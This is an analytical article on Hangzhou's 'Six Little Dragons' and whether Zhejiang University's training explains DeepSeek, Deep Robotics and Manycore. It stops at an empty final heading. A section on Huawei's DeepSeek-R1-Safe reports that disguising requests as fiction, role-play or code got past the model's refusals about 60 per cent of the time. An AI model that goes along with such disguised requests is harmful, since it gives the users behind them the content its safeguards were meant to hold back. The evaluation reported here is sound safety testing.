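# Zhejiang University alumni, DeepSeek and the Hangzhou AI companies

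## The six companies and how they came to be grouped

The "Six Little Dragons" are six technology companies in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China: DeepSeek, Unitree Robotics, Game Science, BrainCo, Deep Robotics and Manycore Tech. The name spread through the Chinese media in early 2025, as DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers, drew worldwide attention. People from Zhejiang University (ZJU, or "Zheda"), a large public research university in the same city, founded three of the six: DeepSeek, Deep Robotics and Manycore. Commentators who asked why these companies appeared in Hangzhou mostly credited the university's training, the city's policies, or both.

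The six have little in common as businesses. DeepSeek builds open-weight large language models, meaning that it publishes their trained parameters so anyone can run and adapt them. Unitree and Deep Robotics both make four-legged robots, but for different buyers. Sixth Tone's *Meet China's 'Six Little Dragons'* (2025) describes Unitree's robots as consumer-friendly and says Deep Robotics courts large customers such as a power utility in Singapore. BrainCo works on devices that read signals from the brain. Manycore started with software for designing rooms and buildings, and Game Science makes video games.

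| Company | Founded | Lead founder | Where the founder studied | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manycore Tech (Qunhe) | 2011 | Huang Xiaohuang, with partners | Zhejiang University | 3D design software, spatial data for robots |
| Game Science | 2014 | Feng Ji, with former Tencent colleagues | Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Wuhan | Video games, above all *Black Myth: Wukong* |
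| BrainCo | 2015, in the United States | Han Bicheng | Harvard University (doctoral studies) | Brain–computer interfaces, bionic hands |
| Unitree Robotics | 2016 | Wang Xingxing | Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, then Shanghai University | Humanoid and quadruped robots |
| Deep Robotics (Yunshenchu) | 2017 | Zhu Qiuguo, with Li Chao | Zhejiang University | Quadruped and wheeled robots for industry |
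| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | Zhejiang University | Open-weight language models |

Wang Xingxing's entry is the easiest to get wrong because he studied at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, which is also in Hangzhou and has a similar name to ZJU but is a separate, less selective institution. Four of the lead founders studied in Hangzhou, three of them at ZJU.

A July 2023 founding date for DeepSeek fits a September 2026 research note in which the brokerage CITIC Securities calls the company only three years old. The note is quoted in *DeepSeek据报备战科创板IPO 相关参股公司有望受益* (2026), an article on the finance portal 东方财富网. The founding is sometimes dated to 2019 instead. That date may come from High-Flyer, the Hangzhou quantitative hedge fund that Liang co-founded and that funded DeepSeek until 2026. High-Flyer was investing in AI computing well before it had a separate company for it.

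### How the name spread

The phrase plays on "four little dragons", a Chinese expression for the fast-growing economies of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) dates the phrase's rise in Chinese media and online discussion to late 2024 and early 2025. An article on the Hangzhou government's English-language website, *'Six Little Dragons of Hangzhou' usher in new era of technological innovation*, credits "online communities" with coining it.

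Some of the companies were famous by then. Game Science had released *Black Myth: Wukong* in August 2024, and the game had sold more than 25 million copies by the following March. DeepSeek launched R1 on 20 January 2025, and large cloud providers in both China and the United States soon offered the model to customers. About a week after the launch, Unitree's humanoid robots danced in the Spring Festival Gala, the lunar new year television show that much of China watches. The phrase was already in use, but these two events introduced it to people with no particular interest in Hangzhou start-ups.

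On 5 February the Communist Party secretary of Guangdong, a rival technology province, mentioned DeepSeek and Unitree alongside Huawei in a new year speech. A state-backed newspaper in neighbouring Jiangsu ran several articles asking why DeepSeek and its peers had emerged in Zhejiang rather than in Jiangsu, and local media in Jinan, the capital of Shandong, asked what their own city could learn. Sixth Tone links this reaction to China's practice of promoting local officials partly on economic growth, which makes provinces compete with one another.

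In mid-February, Liang and Wang Xingxing attended a symposium in Beijing where President Xi Jinping met the heads of private companies. According to the trade publication All About Industries, Premier Li Qiang, the country's second-ranking leader, then used the group's nickname in a keynote speech at the China Development Forum, an annual gathering of officials and foreign executives in Beijing. The nickname had emerged online about three months earlier.

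It remained a nickname. The six companies never applied to join anything, and the list was never a formal programme with criteria or a budget. Whoever first grouped the six chose among companies that had already attracted notice, so the list leaves out every Hangzhou start-up that had the same university nearby and the same officials but failed. The list alone can't show whether a trait shared by several of the six explains their success, because the trait might be just as common among the failures.

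The English names have also caused some confusion. Zhu Qiuguo's company, Deep Robotics, is called Yunshenchu in Chinese, roughly "deep in the clouds", and Geopolitechs mistakenly calls it CloudMinds, a different robotics firm. Manycore appears in some reports as Qunhe and in others as Kujiale or Coohom, after its design software.

### The joint appearance at Wuzhen

The six companies first shared a stage on 7 November 2025, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a canal town in Zhejiang. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business, moderated. Founders represented five of the companies. DeepSeek sent Chen Deli, a senior researcher, in place of its founder, Liang Wenfeng.

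Chen's remarks, which were gloomy for the occasion, got most of the attention because DeepSeek's staff seldom speak in public. He expected a "honeymoon period" of three to five years in which people use AI to solve harder problems and create more value. Over five to ten years, he thought, AI would begin to take jobs, and technology companies should act as "whistle-blowers" by telling the public which jobs were at risk and which skills were losing value. In ten to twenty years, he thought, AI might replace enough human labour to destabilise the social order, and companies would then have to be "guardians" of human safety.

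Chen also explained why he thought AI differed from earlier industrial revolutions. Past tools were objects that human intelligence used, whereas AI could become an intelligence itself. If it surpasses people, it might not create enough new work to replace the work it takes over. In the same session he said that DeepSeek had aimed at artificial general intelligence from the beginning, so his warning was partly about his own employer's product. *Six Little Dragons* (Song, 2025), a report for the state-run *China Daily*, included the line about guardians but left out unemployment.

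The founders talked mostly about their own technical problems. Wang Xingxing said that language models can learn from the whole internet, whereas robot makers collect data on machines of different shapes, and the resulting data are incompatible. Zhu Qiuguo doubted whether robot hands could yet manage long and uncertain tasks. Huang Xiaohuang said that Manycore had shifted from design software towards serving robotics companies after 2023, because their machines must perceive and act in physical space.

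Two of them also praised the city. Wang credited Hangzhou's "vibrant innovation ecosystem" with giving young entrepreneurs a chance. Han Bicheng said BrainCo moved its headquarters to Hangzhou in 2018 because product development in the United States had been slow, and that the company grew fast afterwards. Founders at a conference in their home province have good reason to praise their hosts, and Wang's remark is too general to be strong evidence. Han's account is somewhat better evidence because it describes a decision that had a cost for his company.

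### Where the companies stood at the end of 2026

Manycore was the first to file for a stock market listing, on 14 February 2025, and it now trades in Hong Kong. Its shares rose above HK$40 soon after they began trading. By 10 September 2026 they had fallen more than 70 per cent, to near HK$11, according to the columnist 郭 (2026) in *DeepSeek筹备科创板IPO，“杭州六小龙”身价几何？*.

Unitree's share price was more volatile. The company joined the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, on 19 August 2026. Its shares opened at 1,100 yuan, 629 per cent above the issue price, which valued the company at 444.9 billion yuan, according to the technology news site 钛媒体 (*宇树科技高开629%，总市值达4449亿*, 2026). By 15 October the price had fallen to 404 yuan. It then doubled in 18 trading days, reaching 809 yuan on 10 November (东方财富网, *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元*, 2026), before falling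 again. On 23 November it was trading at about 652 yuan, which valued the company at 263.7 billion yuan (卢, *持续拉升，宇树科技涨超10%，市值超2600亿元*, 2026).

That valuation is about 40 per cent below the opening value but still more than four times the value at the issue price. It is also about 155 times Unitree's 2025 revenue of 1.70 billion yuan, on which the company made a net profit of 278 million. The business is growing and profitable, with a profit of 274 million yuan in the first half of 2026 against a loss a year earlier. But the share price is a poor measure of what the company has achieved, because it can halve and double within three months.

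Deep Robotics is much smaller and has not yet listed. The Shanghai exchange accepted its STAR Market application on 18 May 2026 and sent a first round of 15 questions, which the company answered on 7 August in 411 pages. The reporter 曹 (2026) examines the updated prospectus of 28 September in *刚扭亏就变脸，“杭州六小龙”云深处“带伤”IPO*. Revenue more than tripled in 2025, to 337 million yuan, and the company made its first annual profit, 28.7 million yuan. But in the first half of 2026 it lost 8.8 million yuan on revenue of 259 million.

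The company explains that it delivered large batches of low-margin models. The average price of its X series, which brings in nearly half of revenue, fell from 287,500 yuan a unit to 228,200. One customer, named in the prospectus only as "A1", is developing similar robots or buying its way into the field, and its orders may shrink or stop if it succeeds. The half-year loss probably overstates the trouble, since many buyers are government bodies and state-owned enterprises that complete their purchases in the fourth quarter. Deep Robotics expects a profit for 2026 as a whole but warns that it may not make one. It was not among the six companies that went before a listing committee in November, nor among the eight whose applications ended that month, according to the monthly tally by 王 (2026), *IPO月报｜11月A股首发上会数略有回升*.

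BrainCo filed for a Hong Kong listing in January 2026 and was still waiting in October. It also faces scrutiny in the United States, where it began. According to Geopolitechs, a House of Representatives committee asked two government departments in September 2025 to investigate whether BrainCo's devices had collected brain data from students and athletes there, and whether the company was hiding links to China's government or military. Game Science had no listing under way as of September.

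DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. Its first round closed in June at about 51 billion yuan, with Liang as the largest single contributor, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (2026). By September CITIC Securities was examining the company's books for a STAR Market listing, but the two had not yet signed the formal agreement that begins the process. A later round raised 15 billion dollars, nearly twice the original target, and the listing could come early in 2027, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

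DeepSeek has about 300 employees. 金融界's *新股消息* (2026) reported that the company announced 150 more openings in September, after ByteDance, Xiaomi and other competitors had hired away some of its researchers. The same article reported that funds under DeepSeek put about 141 million yuan into Unitree's share offering, a rare financial link among the six companies.

The six companies are very unequal in value. In September 郭 put DeepSeek at about 500 billion yuan, Unitree at about 210 billion, and each of the other four at between 10 and 20 billion. These are a commentator's round numbers, and four of the six companies have no public share price, but the gap is too wide for the exact figures to matter. Because of this gap, it is rather uninformative to say that three of the six have ZJU founders. Those three are the most valuable company and two of the small ones, and the second most valuable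 was founded by a graduate of Zhejiang Sci-Tech.

### Zhejiang University

ZJU traces its history to 1897 and took its present form in 1998, when the government merged four universities in Hangzhou. It has more than 60,000 full-time students, most of them on campuses in the city, and belongs to the C9 League, a group of nine elite Chinese universities. It ranked first in the world by number of papers in the 2025 Leiden Ranking, which Leiden University in the Netherlands compiles from papers in international journals. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, met young developers at ZJU when he visited Hangzhou in March 2025. Sixth Tone attributes the cluster's formation in Hangzhou partly to the university, along with Alibaba's pull on skilled workers and a local government that tends to leave companies alone. Because ZJU is so large, many local founders would have ties to it even if its teaching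 were ordinary.

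## What connects three of the companies to Zhejiang University

The claim that ZJU alumni founded three of the six companies conflates four kinds of connection: a founder may have earned a degree at the university, the founders may have met there, the product may have come from research in a university laboratory, or the company and the university may work together now.

The three companies' connections to ZJU differ widely in how much they could explain. A degree alone explains little, given the university's size. A product that began in a ZJU laboratory is much stronger evidence, because the university then paid for part of its development.

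| | DeepSeek | Deep Robotics | Manycore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder has a ZJU degree | Yes | Yes | Two of the three founders |
| Founders met at ZJU | Only through High-Flyer, the parent fund | Very likely | Two of the three founders |
| Product came from a ZJU laboratory | No | Yes, at least the first robot | No, though one founder learned computer graphics in one |
| Works with ZJU now | No sign of it | Probably | No sign of it |

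### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, the son of two primary school teachers from rural Guangdong, entered ZJU in 2002 at 17. His score in the national entrance examination would have got him into Tsinghua University in Beijing, but he preferred ZJU's course. He took a bachelor's degree in electronic information engineering in 2007 and a master's in information and communication engineering in 2010.

Liang's master's thesis was about tracking objects with a low-cost PTZ camera, which has motors that pan, tilt and zoom it. A tracking program has to find the same object in each new frame. With a PTZ camera, it must also steer the camera to keep the object in view, and every movement shifts the whole background. This is a problem in machine vision, the field of Liang's supervisor, Xiang Zhiyu. In the thesis, Liang thanked Xiang for introducing him to the field and for often going through the code with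 him "line by line", according to *Cracking the code* (2025), Zhejiang University's article about its part in the success of the "Six Little Dragons". That detail is rather specific for a student's customary thanks to a supervisor, and there is no reason to doubt it, although the university had an obvious reason to quote it.

Liang's degree is real, and he seems to have had close personal supervision, but the design of DeepSeek's models could not have come from his laboratory work. The models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, seven years after Liang finished his thesis. He may well have carried over general habits of programming and experiment from his camera work.

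He also spent most of the intervening years in finance. After graduating he moved to a cheap flat in Chengdu, in south-western China, and tried to apply AI in several fields, succeeding only when he turned to trading. He co-founded an investment firm in Hangzhou in 2013 and High-Flyer in 2016. A separate AI research business followed in 2019, when the fund managed more than 10 billion yuan. In 2021 Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia graphics chips. By May 2023, when he announced that High-Flyer would pursue artificial general intelligence, the fund owned 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors, bought before the United States restricted their export to China. DeepSeek therefore grew much more directly out of the fund than out of any university laboratory.

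But High-Flyer has its own connection to ZJU. During the 2008 financial crisis, while still a student, Liang formed a team with classmates to collect market data and try machine learning on trading. Xu Jin, his partner in the 2013 firm, also graduated from ZJU. In February 2016 Liang set up the High-Flyer partnership with two engineering classmates. Before DeepSeek took outside money, that partnership held 99 per cent of it and Liang personally held the other 1 per cent.

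These classmates may have mattered more to DeepSeek's existence than anything in Liang's thesis. It is less clear how much credit Zhejiang University deserves for them. It brought able engineering students together, as any selective university does, but the students chose finance themselves. The university notes that it already offered electives in machine learning and in pattern recognition and neural networks when Liang was there, but it does not say that he took either.

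### Deep Robotics

Deep Robotics has by far the closest connection of the three. Zhu Qiuguo joined ZJUDancer, the university's team of football-playing humanoid robots, as an undergraduate in 2006. He worked on software and hardware under Xiong Rong, a professor in the College of Control Science and Engineering. The team played in RoboCup, an international competition in which robots play without human control. Zhu has called competing "the ultimate training ground", because it made him combine theory with practice and pick up new ideas quickly.

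Zhu finished his studies in 2011 and stayed at the university, where he became an associate professor. His projects there included Wukong, a table-tennis robot unrelated to Game Science's video game. Zhejiang University also credits him with two four-legged robots, Chitu and Jueying, which share their names with famous warhorses of China's Three Kingdoms period.

Zhu first came across the walking robots of the American company Boston Dynamics in about 2011 and resolved to fill the gap in China, according to *云深处IPO*, an article by the financial news outlet 投资者网 (2026) on Deep Robotics' prospectus and its replies to the Shanghai exchange. In 2017 he founded Deep Robotics in a ZJU laboratory with Li Chao, who has a ZJU doctorate and is now its chief technology officer. There is no record of whether the two men first met in that laboratory, but their partnership probably came from there.

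The timing suggests that the company's first product came out of the university too. Deep Robotics was registered in late November 2017 with capital of 500,000 yuan, about 75,000 US dollars at the time, and launched the first Jueying robot a few months later. It could hardly have designed a walking robot from scratch so quickly with so little money. The university counts Jueying, which the company calls its first product, among Zhu's academic achievements. Both descriptions make sense if the robot began in the laboratory and the company took it to market.

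Deep Robotics still uses the Jueying name for its four-legged robots, the Jueying X and Jueying Lite series, which brought in about 73 per cent of its revenue in 2025. The machines themselves have changed a great deal. The X30 model of 2023 can work at temperatures from −20 to 55 °C, a range that inspection work requires but laboratory demonstrations don't. The company's first customers were businesses that wanted robots for inspecting power equipment and for emergency work. The university can take credit for starting the Jueying line, and perhaps for the idea that a Chinese laboratory could build such a robot. Investors funded most of the later engineering. The company raised more than 1.5 billion yuan in 11 rounds over the seven years after its first investors arrived in 2018.

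#### Who owned the company

Zhu put up all the 500,000 yuan himself and at first owned the whole company. Before the first outside investment, he transferred 15 per cent to Li Chao without charge. 投资者网 suggests he did so to keep talented people. The transfer also ended the odd arrangement in which a company with more than one founder had only one owner.

In its first round of questions about the company's share awards, the Shanghai exchange asked whether anyone was holding shares on behalf of someone else, whether the awards had passed improper benefits to anyone, and whether they could lead to disputes. These questions matter for a company that came out of a university, because a colleague or an official could in principle have an interest that the share register doesn't show. The questions are not evidence of wrongdoing.

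Repeated fundraising has since diluted the founders' stakes. Zhu remains the controlling shareholder, with 31.05 per cent of the votes. 投资者网 also names Li, a vehicle for employees' shares and three investment firms as holders of more than 5 per cent. The university is not among them. It could have a smaller or indirect stake, but it does not appear to have taken a large one in return for the use of its laboratory.

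#### Patents and Zhu's university post

Ownership of the technology is separate from ownership of the company. Under Chinese patent law, an invention an employee makes as part of the job normally belongs to the employer. ZJU would therefore normally own the patents on robots that Zhu designed as a university employee, and Deep Robotics would need to buy them, license them or design around them.

Regulators look closely at this when an academic's company applies for a listing. *高校及科研院所人员创业的重点关注问题及解决思路* (许莹, 王琼兴, 朱京统 and colleagues, 2022), by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, reviews the questions regulators ask. They ask whether the company's core technology and products involve the university's intellectual property. If so, the company has to show that it owns the rights or can use them for a long time, and that it acquired them properly. Regulators also ask whether the university's remaining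 patents could let it compete with the company, and whether the company still depends on the university to develop new technology.

The exchange's 15 questions to Deep Robotics covered technology, research and compliance, but 投资者网 gives no details about patents. It is unclear on what terms the laboratory's work passed to the company, or whether ZJU received anything for it. If the company bought or licensed a substantial set of patents, the university supplied technology as well as people. If there was little to transfer, the university's main contribution was probably Zhu's salary, the laboratory and the years of practice.

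Zhu's present position at the university is also uncertain. He was an associate professor when he founded the company, and in March 2025 Zhejiang University was still describing his work at its Rocktiger-hill Robot Innovation Base, alongside projects on medical robots and autonomous driving. That suggests he still has some relationship with the university, but doesn't show what kind. He could lawfully hold both jobs. As 陈晓窗 and 赵雯煜 of the law firm Guantao explain in *科技成果转化专题(三)*, Chinese law allows the scientific staff of publicly funded universities to take paid part-time work if they do their main job, avoid conflicts of interest and have the university's consent.

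### Manycore

Huang Xiaohuang and Chen Hang met in 2003 in the "mixed class" of ZJU's Chu Kochen Honors College. Its students spend two years on mathematics, physics, chemistry and computing before they specialise. Both men graduated in computer science in June 2007. Chen remembers the class for its exceptional students and good teachers, and says its collaborative atmosphere helped him grow.

Huang also started research early. In his second semester he joined the laboratory of Bao Hujun, a professor of computer science, where he attended group meetings and worked on projects. Bao introduced him to computer graphics, which led him to GPU computing, the use of graphics processors for general calculation. Manycore's first business depended on both. Its design software has to render a room, which means calculating how light from each lamp and window falls on every visible surface. This involves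 a huge number of small, similar steps, and a graphics processor can do thousands at once.

What Huang learned in Bao's group at the university plausibly contributed to Manycore's product, but there is no sign that the company took over software or a prototype from the group, as Deep Robotics appears to have done with Jueying. Huang also gained much of his relevant experience elsewhere. According to Manycore's May 2026 circular to shareholders, he received a master's degree in computer science from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in May 2010, then worked at Nvidia from July 2010 to June 2011. He helped to design and develop CUDA, the software that lets programmers run general calculations on Nvidia's chips. That work is at least as close to Manycore's technology as his undergraduate research in graphics, and it is more recent.

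The circular also lists a third co-founder of Manycore besides the two classmates: Zhu Hao, its chief technology officer, who has no reported relation to Deep Robotics' Zhu Qiuguo. He took his first degree at Tsinghua and a master's at Illinois in May 2009, and worked at Microsoft and Amazon. Chen also took a master's at Illinois, in December 2010. Illinois is therefore the only university that all three founders attended, and their studies there very probably overlapped.

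If ZJU deserves credit for Manycore because two of the founders studied there, Illinois deserves some on the same grounds, though the Chinese press rarely gives it any. Still, calling Manycore an Illinois company instead would go too far. Huang and Chen had known each other for years before they went to America, and in May 2026 they held about 24 per cent of the shares between them, against Zhu Hao's 4 per cent. Zhu Hao also stayed at Amazon until March 2012, about nine months after Huang left Nvidia, which suggests that he joined a little later.

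Huang told Fortune (2026) that he returned to China because the American economy was doing badly while Chinese real estate was booming, and a property boom meant many new homes to design and furnish. His explanation had nothing to do with either university. The investor Jixun Foo, now a director of the company, was attracted by the software. He had used 3D design programs when he worked on printers at Hewlett-Packard, and he liked the idea of applying them to physical spaces. Foo studied in Singapore, so his support does not look like a favour between alumni.

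There is also little sign of a current link between Manycore and the university. Huang and Chen are the only ZJU graduates among the nine directors whose careers the circular describes, and none of the nine represents the university. Both founders speak warmly of ZJU, and Huang says his years there shaped his whole system of values. Zhejiang University's article about its influence mentions no joint project with Manycore, though it would have been a natural place to mention one.

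### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

In September 2025 the telecommunications and chip company Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had adapted with ZJU researchers. Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before public release, and the new version was meant to refuse more reliably than the original.

The developers trained the model to avoid toxic and harmful speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal activity. They did this by post-training, which means training the finished R1 further rather than building a new model. Huawei used 1,000 of its own Ascend AI chips for the work, according to a Reuters report by Baptista. The tests covered 14 common kinds of threat (Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*).

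Huawei reported that the model was "nearly 100% successful" against these threats when they appeared openly. The rate fell to about 40 per cent when testers disguised the request, for instance by setting it in a fictional scenario, asking the model to play a role or putting the words into code. Huawei also gave an overall score of 83 per cent, which it put 8 to 15 per cent above the original R1 and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A simple average of the two success rates would be 70, so the overall score must give more weight to the open requests or include other tests. The comparison implies that the original R1 scored around 70 to 75 per cent, so it already refused a good deal before the adaptation. By Huawei's figures, the adaptation reduced R1's general performance by less than 1 per cent.

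These results put political questions in the same category as incitement to crime. So a high score shows that the model refuses what Chinese regulators want it to refuse, which is only partly what a safety researcher elsewhere would mean by "safe". The published figures don't report political questions separately, so we can't tell how much of the improvement concerned politics.

Baptista found no apparent involvement in the project by DeepSeek or Liang, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Huawei and the university did not need the company's help because R1 is an open-weight model. Researchers at a university with no connection to Liang could have done the same. The project is good evidence that ZJU works with Huawei.

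## The argument that the university's training explains the companies

In March 2025, soon after DeepSeek became famous, Zhejiang University attributed its influence on the companies to its early courses in AI, its broad approach to study and its student competitions. A month later it went further, claiming in the press release *From DeepSeek to DEEP Robotics* (2025) that its "pipeline of innovators is no coincidence" but the result of a deliberate strategy.

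The Economist's *Behind DeepSeek lies a dazzling Chinese university*, from early 2025, makes a similar case from outside the university. It credits Hangzhou's location and officials, along with the university's ability to "attract and foster talent". According to the article, ZJU draws more daring students than most Chinese universities, and its professors encourage them to dabble across disciplines in a "mistake-tolerant" atmosphere.

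Neither the university nor The Economist sets the argument out in steps. To explain the three companies, it needs something like these premises:

1. ZJU teaches differently, with early AI courses, broad study, competitions and a tolerance of failure.
2. The founders of DeepSeek, Deep Robotics and Manycore received that teaching.
3. The teaching gave them what their companies needed.
4. Without it, there would be fewer such companies, or weaker ones.

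Most of the evidence about the teaching comes from ZJU itself, which has more reason to publicise its famous graduates than the ones whose companies failed. The Economist's reporting is only partly independent, since it took several of its facts about the university from officials and alumni.

### What ZJU taught, and when

ZJU started early, setting up its computer science department and admitting its first master's students in AI in 1978. But most of the reforms it now advertises came too late to explain the companies. Media OutReach Newswire's *Fueling Hangzhou's Global AI Rise* (2025), a promotional release, claims that Liang's rise "vividly testifies" to the university's success in AI education. It then lists an undergraduate AI major launched in 2018, a joint course with five other universities for students outside computing in 2021, and compulsory AI classes from 2024. Huang and Chen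 graduated in 2007, Liang finished in 2010 and Zhu in 2011, so none of them could have taken any of these programmes as students.

The list is much shorter for the years when the founders were students: two AI electives, the mixed class, the robot football team and an entrepreneurship class that began in 1999. ZJU doesn't compare its courses from that time with those of other leading Chinese universities, and pattern recognition was not an unusual subject for an engineering department by the mid-2000s.

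The entrepreneurship class, formally the Intensive Training Program for Innovation and Entrepreneurship, has a better claim to be unusual. Zhejiang University describes it as the first of its kind in China. University officials told The Economist that on average a fifth of its members start a company within five years of graduating. For the class's twentieth anniversary, the university counted over 200 entrepreneurs among more than 1,000 people trained, which is also about a fifth, but with no five-year limit. They had set up 128 companies. Zhejiang University's undated page *Innovation & Enterprenuership* gives 15 per cent, from when the class had just over 600 graduates.

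Even 15 per cent would be high for an ordinary group of students, but these students were selected for an entrepreneurship class. The university says it admits 40 a year. A student on the programme, kilig1210, writes in *ITP* that it admits 50, chosen from second-year undergraduates in many subjects. People who apply for such a class at that age presumably want to start companies already, and the university then chooses among them. Measuring what the teaching adds would require comparing the class's members with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The university does not appear to have published such a comparison.

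### Whether the founders received it

There is no sign that any of the three lead founders took the entrepreneurship class. *Backstory* (2019), Zhejiang University's article about its alumni's companies, names Duan Wei of the mobile advertising company Mobvista and Fang Yi of GeTui as graduates of the class. In March 2025, the university had a strong incentive to claim Liang, Zhu or Huang for the class too, but it didn't mention the class. It said Huang and Chen were in the mixed class, a different programme at the same honors college. This omission doesn't prove that none of the three took the entrepreneurship class, but it would be rather hard to explain if one of them had. The one-fifth figure therefore has no known bearing on these companies.

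Liang's degrees were in engineering, although The Economist says he studied artificial intelligence at ZJU, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter that translated a 2023 interview with him, describes him as "pursuing an AI degree". ZJU had no undergraduate AI major until years after he left. His thesis gave him training in machine vision, a branch of AI, but there is no evidence that he took either of the AI electives.

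ChinaTalk also describes Liang as convinced, while at ZJU, that AI "would change the world", a belief that many people dismissed. A supervisor who worked on machine vision may have encouraged him, which would support the argument. But if most people around him thought the idea foolish, he probably didn't just absorb it from the curriculum.

Liang's early failures to find a use for AI are not examples of ZJU's tolerance of failure, because they came in Chengdu after he had graduated.

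Zhu fits the premise much better. He spent years on a competition team under a ZJU professor, which is the kind of training the university says it offers. He also benefited from its attitude to business. The Economist reports that Chinese universities are typically uneasy about business distracting from academic work, whereas ZJU has helped its scientists commercialise their findings for decades and set up an institute to do so in 2009. That support matters a good deal for a company whose founder was on the university's staff, but it is a policy for employees and has little to do with how ZJU trains students.

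Huang and Chen also received the broad teaching, because the mixed class was built around it. So the premise holds for Deep Robotics and Manycore, but only partly for DeepSeek, the company that prompted the question.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

Deep Robotics needed practical experience with walking robots, and Zhu plainly got much of his at ZJU. Manycore needed computer graphics, which Huang began to learn there. DeepSeek needed money, chips and people who could design large language models. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* credits the company with changes to its models' architecture that made them so much cheaper to run that they set off a price war among Chinese developers. Liang had to hire researchers who could make such changes, and if ZJU's training explains DeepSeek, we might expect many of them to have trained there too.

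In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Stanford University researchers Zegart and Johnston (2025) tried to trace the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers, up to and including the one on R1. They looked each person up in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly papers and authors, and were able to analyse 211. The Hoover Institution, the Stanford policy institute that published the study, published an update by the same pair in June 2026. The update covers seven papers and 356 authors, 282 of whom had usable profiles.

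| Institution | April 2025 study (211 people) | June 2026 update (282 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates | 53 (25%) | 104 (37%) |
| Tsinghua University | 16 (8%) | 46 (16%) |
| Peking University | 21 (10%) | 29 (10%) |
| Zhejiang University | 8 (4%) | 25 (9%) |

These figures count anyone with a past or present affiliation, so a person who studied at Peking and then at Tsinghua appears in both rows. The Academy's total of 53 people in the 2025 study covers 153 affiliated institutions, and only 18 of those people had a direct link to the Academy itself.

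ZJU's share more than doubled between the two studies. DeepSeek may have hired more ZJU graduates, but the update also used a stricter rule for including authors, so the two groups are not fully comparable. The share itself is more useful than the increase. About one researcher in eleven had a link to ZJU, a respectable share for one university, but Tsinghua, in Beijing, more than 1,000 kilometres from DeepSeek's home city, supplied nearly twice as many.

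#### The trouble with shared names

OpenAlex can merge two or more people whose names look the same into a single profile, which then combines their publications, employers and foreign travels. This weakness matters a lot for this team because many different Chinese names look identical in Latin letters.

The 2025 study shows several signs of merged profiles. Zegart and Johnston describe Liang as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States during his career, but his biography mentions no such moves. Their list of the team's American affiliations includes the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, a cancer centre in Houston and a children's hospital in Boston. The researchers in their data had published 61 works on average. Zegart and Johnston conclude that the team was "not so green after all", contrary to the common story that DeepSeek relied on inexperienced people. They may be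 partly right, since the median was still 24, but merged profiles would also make a young team look well published.

The errors could raise or lower ZJU's count. ZJU publishes more papers than any other university, so a DeepSeek researcher's namesake is more likely to work there than almost anywhere else, and confusing the two would inflate the count. But OpenAlex takes affiliations from papers, so it would miss anyone who took a degree at ZJU without publishing. The update also leaves out 74 authors who had no usable profile. If they are mostly junior staff, as the authors with missing data in the first study seem to have been, some could be recent ZJU graduates.

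#### Counting degrees by hand

Searching for the researchers' own web pages and professional profiles is slower but avoids most of these problems. Allen (2025), who studies higher education at Soka University of America, did this in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*. He chose 31 people, including the core contributors to several DeepSeek papers and others marked in the papers as having left the company, and found where 22 of them had studied.

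ZJU awarded one undergraduate degree and one graduate degree in this group, while Peking University awarded four undergraduate and nine graduate degrees. Tsinghua awarded four graduate degrees. An earlier version of the essay, College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, lists the people by name. Junxiao Song earned an undergraduate degree at ZJU and then a doctorate in Hong Kong, and Zhuoshu Li earned a master's at ZJU. Both were among the 18 core contributors to R1, so the university can claim some part in the model that made DeepSeek famous.

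The two ZJU graduates make up 9 per cent of the 22 people, the same share as in the 2026 update, though with numbers this small the match is probably luck. The gap between ZJU and Peking is less likely to be luck, because nine of the 22, or 41 per cent, had a Peking degree. Allen also looked up 13 academics and industry researchers who had supervised members of the team during their graduate studies, and found that none of them worked at ZJU.

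The names can also be used to check the larger study. Allen found that Peiyi Wang had a doctorate from Peking University, while Zegart and Johnston place Wang at Boston College, among those who went to the United States and stayed. Allen traced both of Daya Guo's degrees to Sun Yat-sen University in southern China, while Zegart and Johnston describe a career that passes through Britain and America. Visiting posts might explain some differences like these. The hand count is still the better source for where people took their degrees, even though it covers far fewer people and lacks this information for nine of its 31.

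#### Whom Liang hires

Liang's own account fits the hand count. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025) quotes his interview with the Chinese media outlet 36Kr, in which he described his staff as recent graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and a few people who had graduated some years earlier. He also said that the people behind the company's V2 model were "all local". In context, this means that none had returned from overseas, not that they came from Hangzhou.

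He had already told 36Kr in 2023 that "basic skills, creativity, and passion" matter much more than experience in the long run (Fortune, 2025). High-Flyer had hired in a similar way, and credited its growth partly to choosing promising people with little experience. This may reflect ZJU's broad teaching, but it could just as well be a sensible policy for a small company competing for staff with much bigger ones.

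Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek gives ZJU special attention. Allen quotes analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, who report that DeepSeek regularly holds recruitment events at Peking and Zhejiang universities, "where many of the staff graduated from". That is compatible with 25 researchers out of 282. DeepSeek seems to recruit from China's elite universities as a group, including ZJU.

Nobody appears to have made a similar count for Deep Robotics or Manycore. ZJU's share could well be higher at Deep Robotics, which began in one of the university's laboratories.

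### Whether three out of six is a lot

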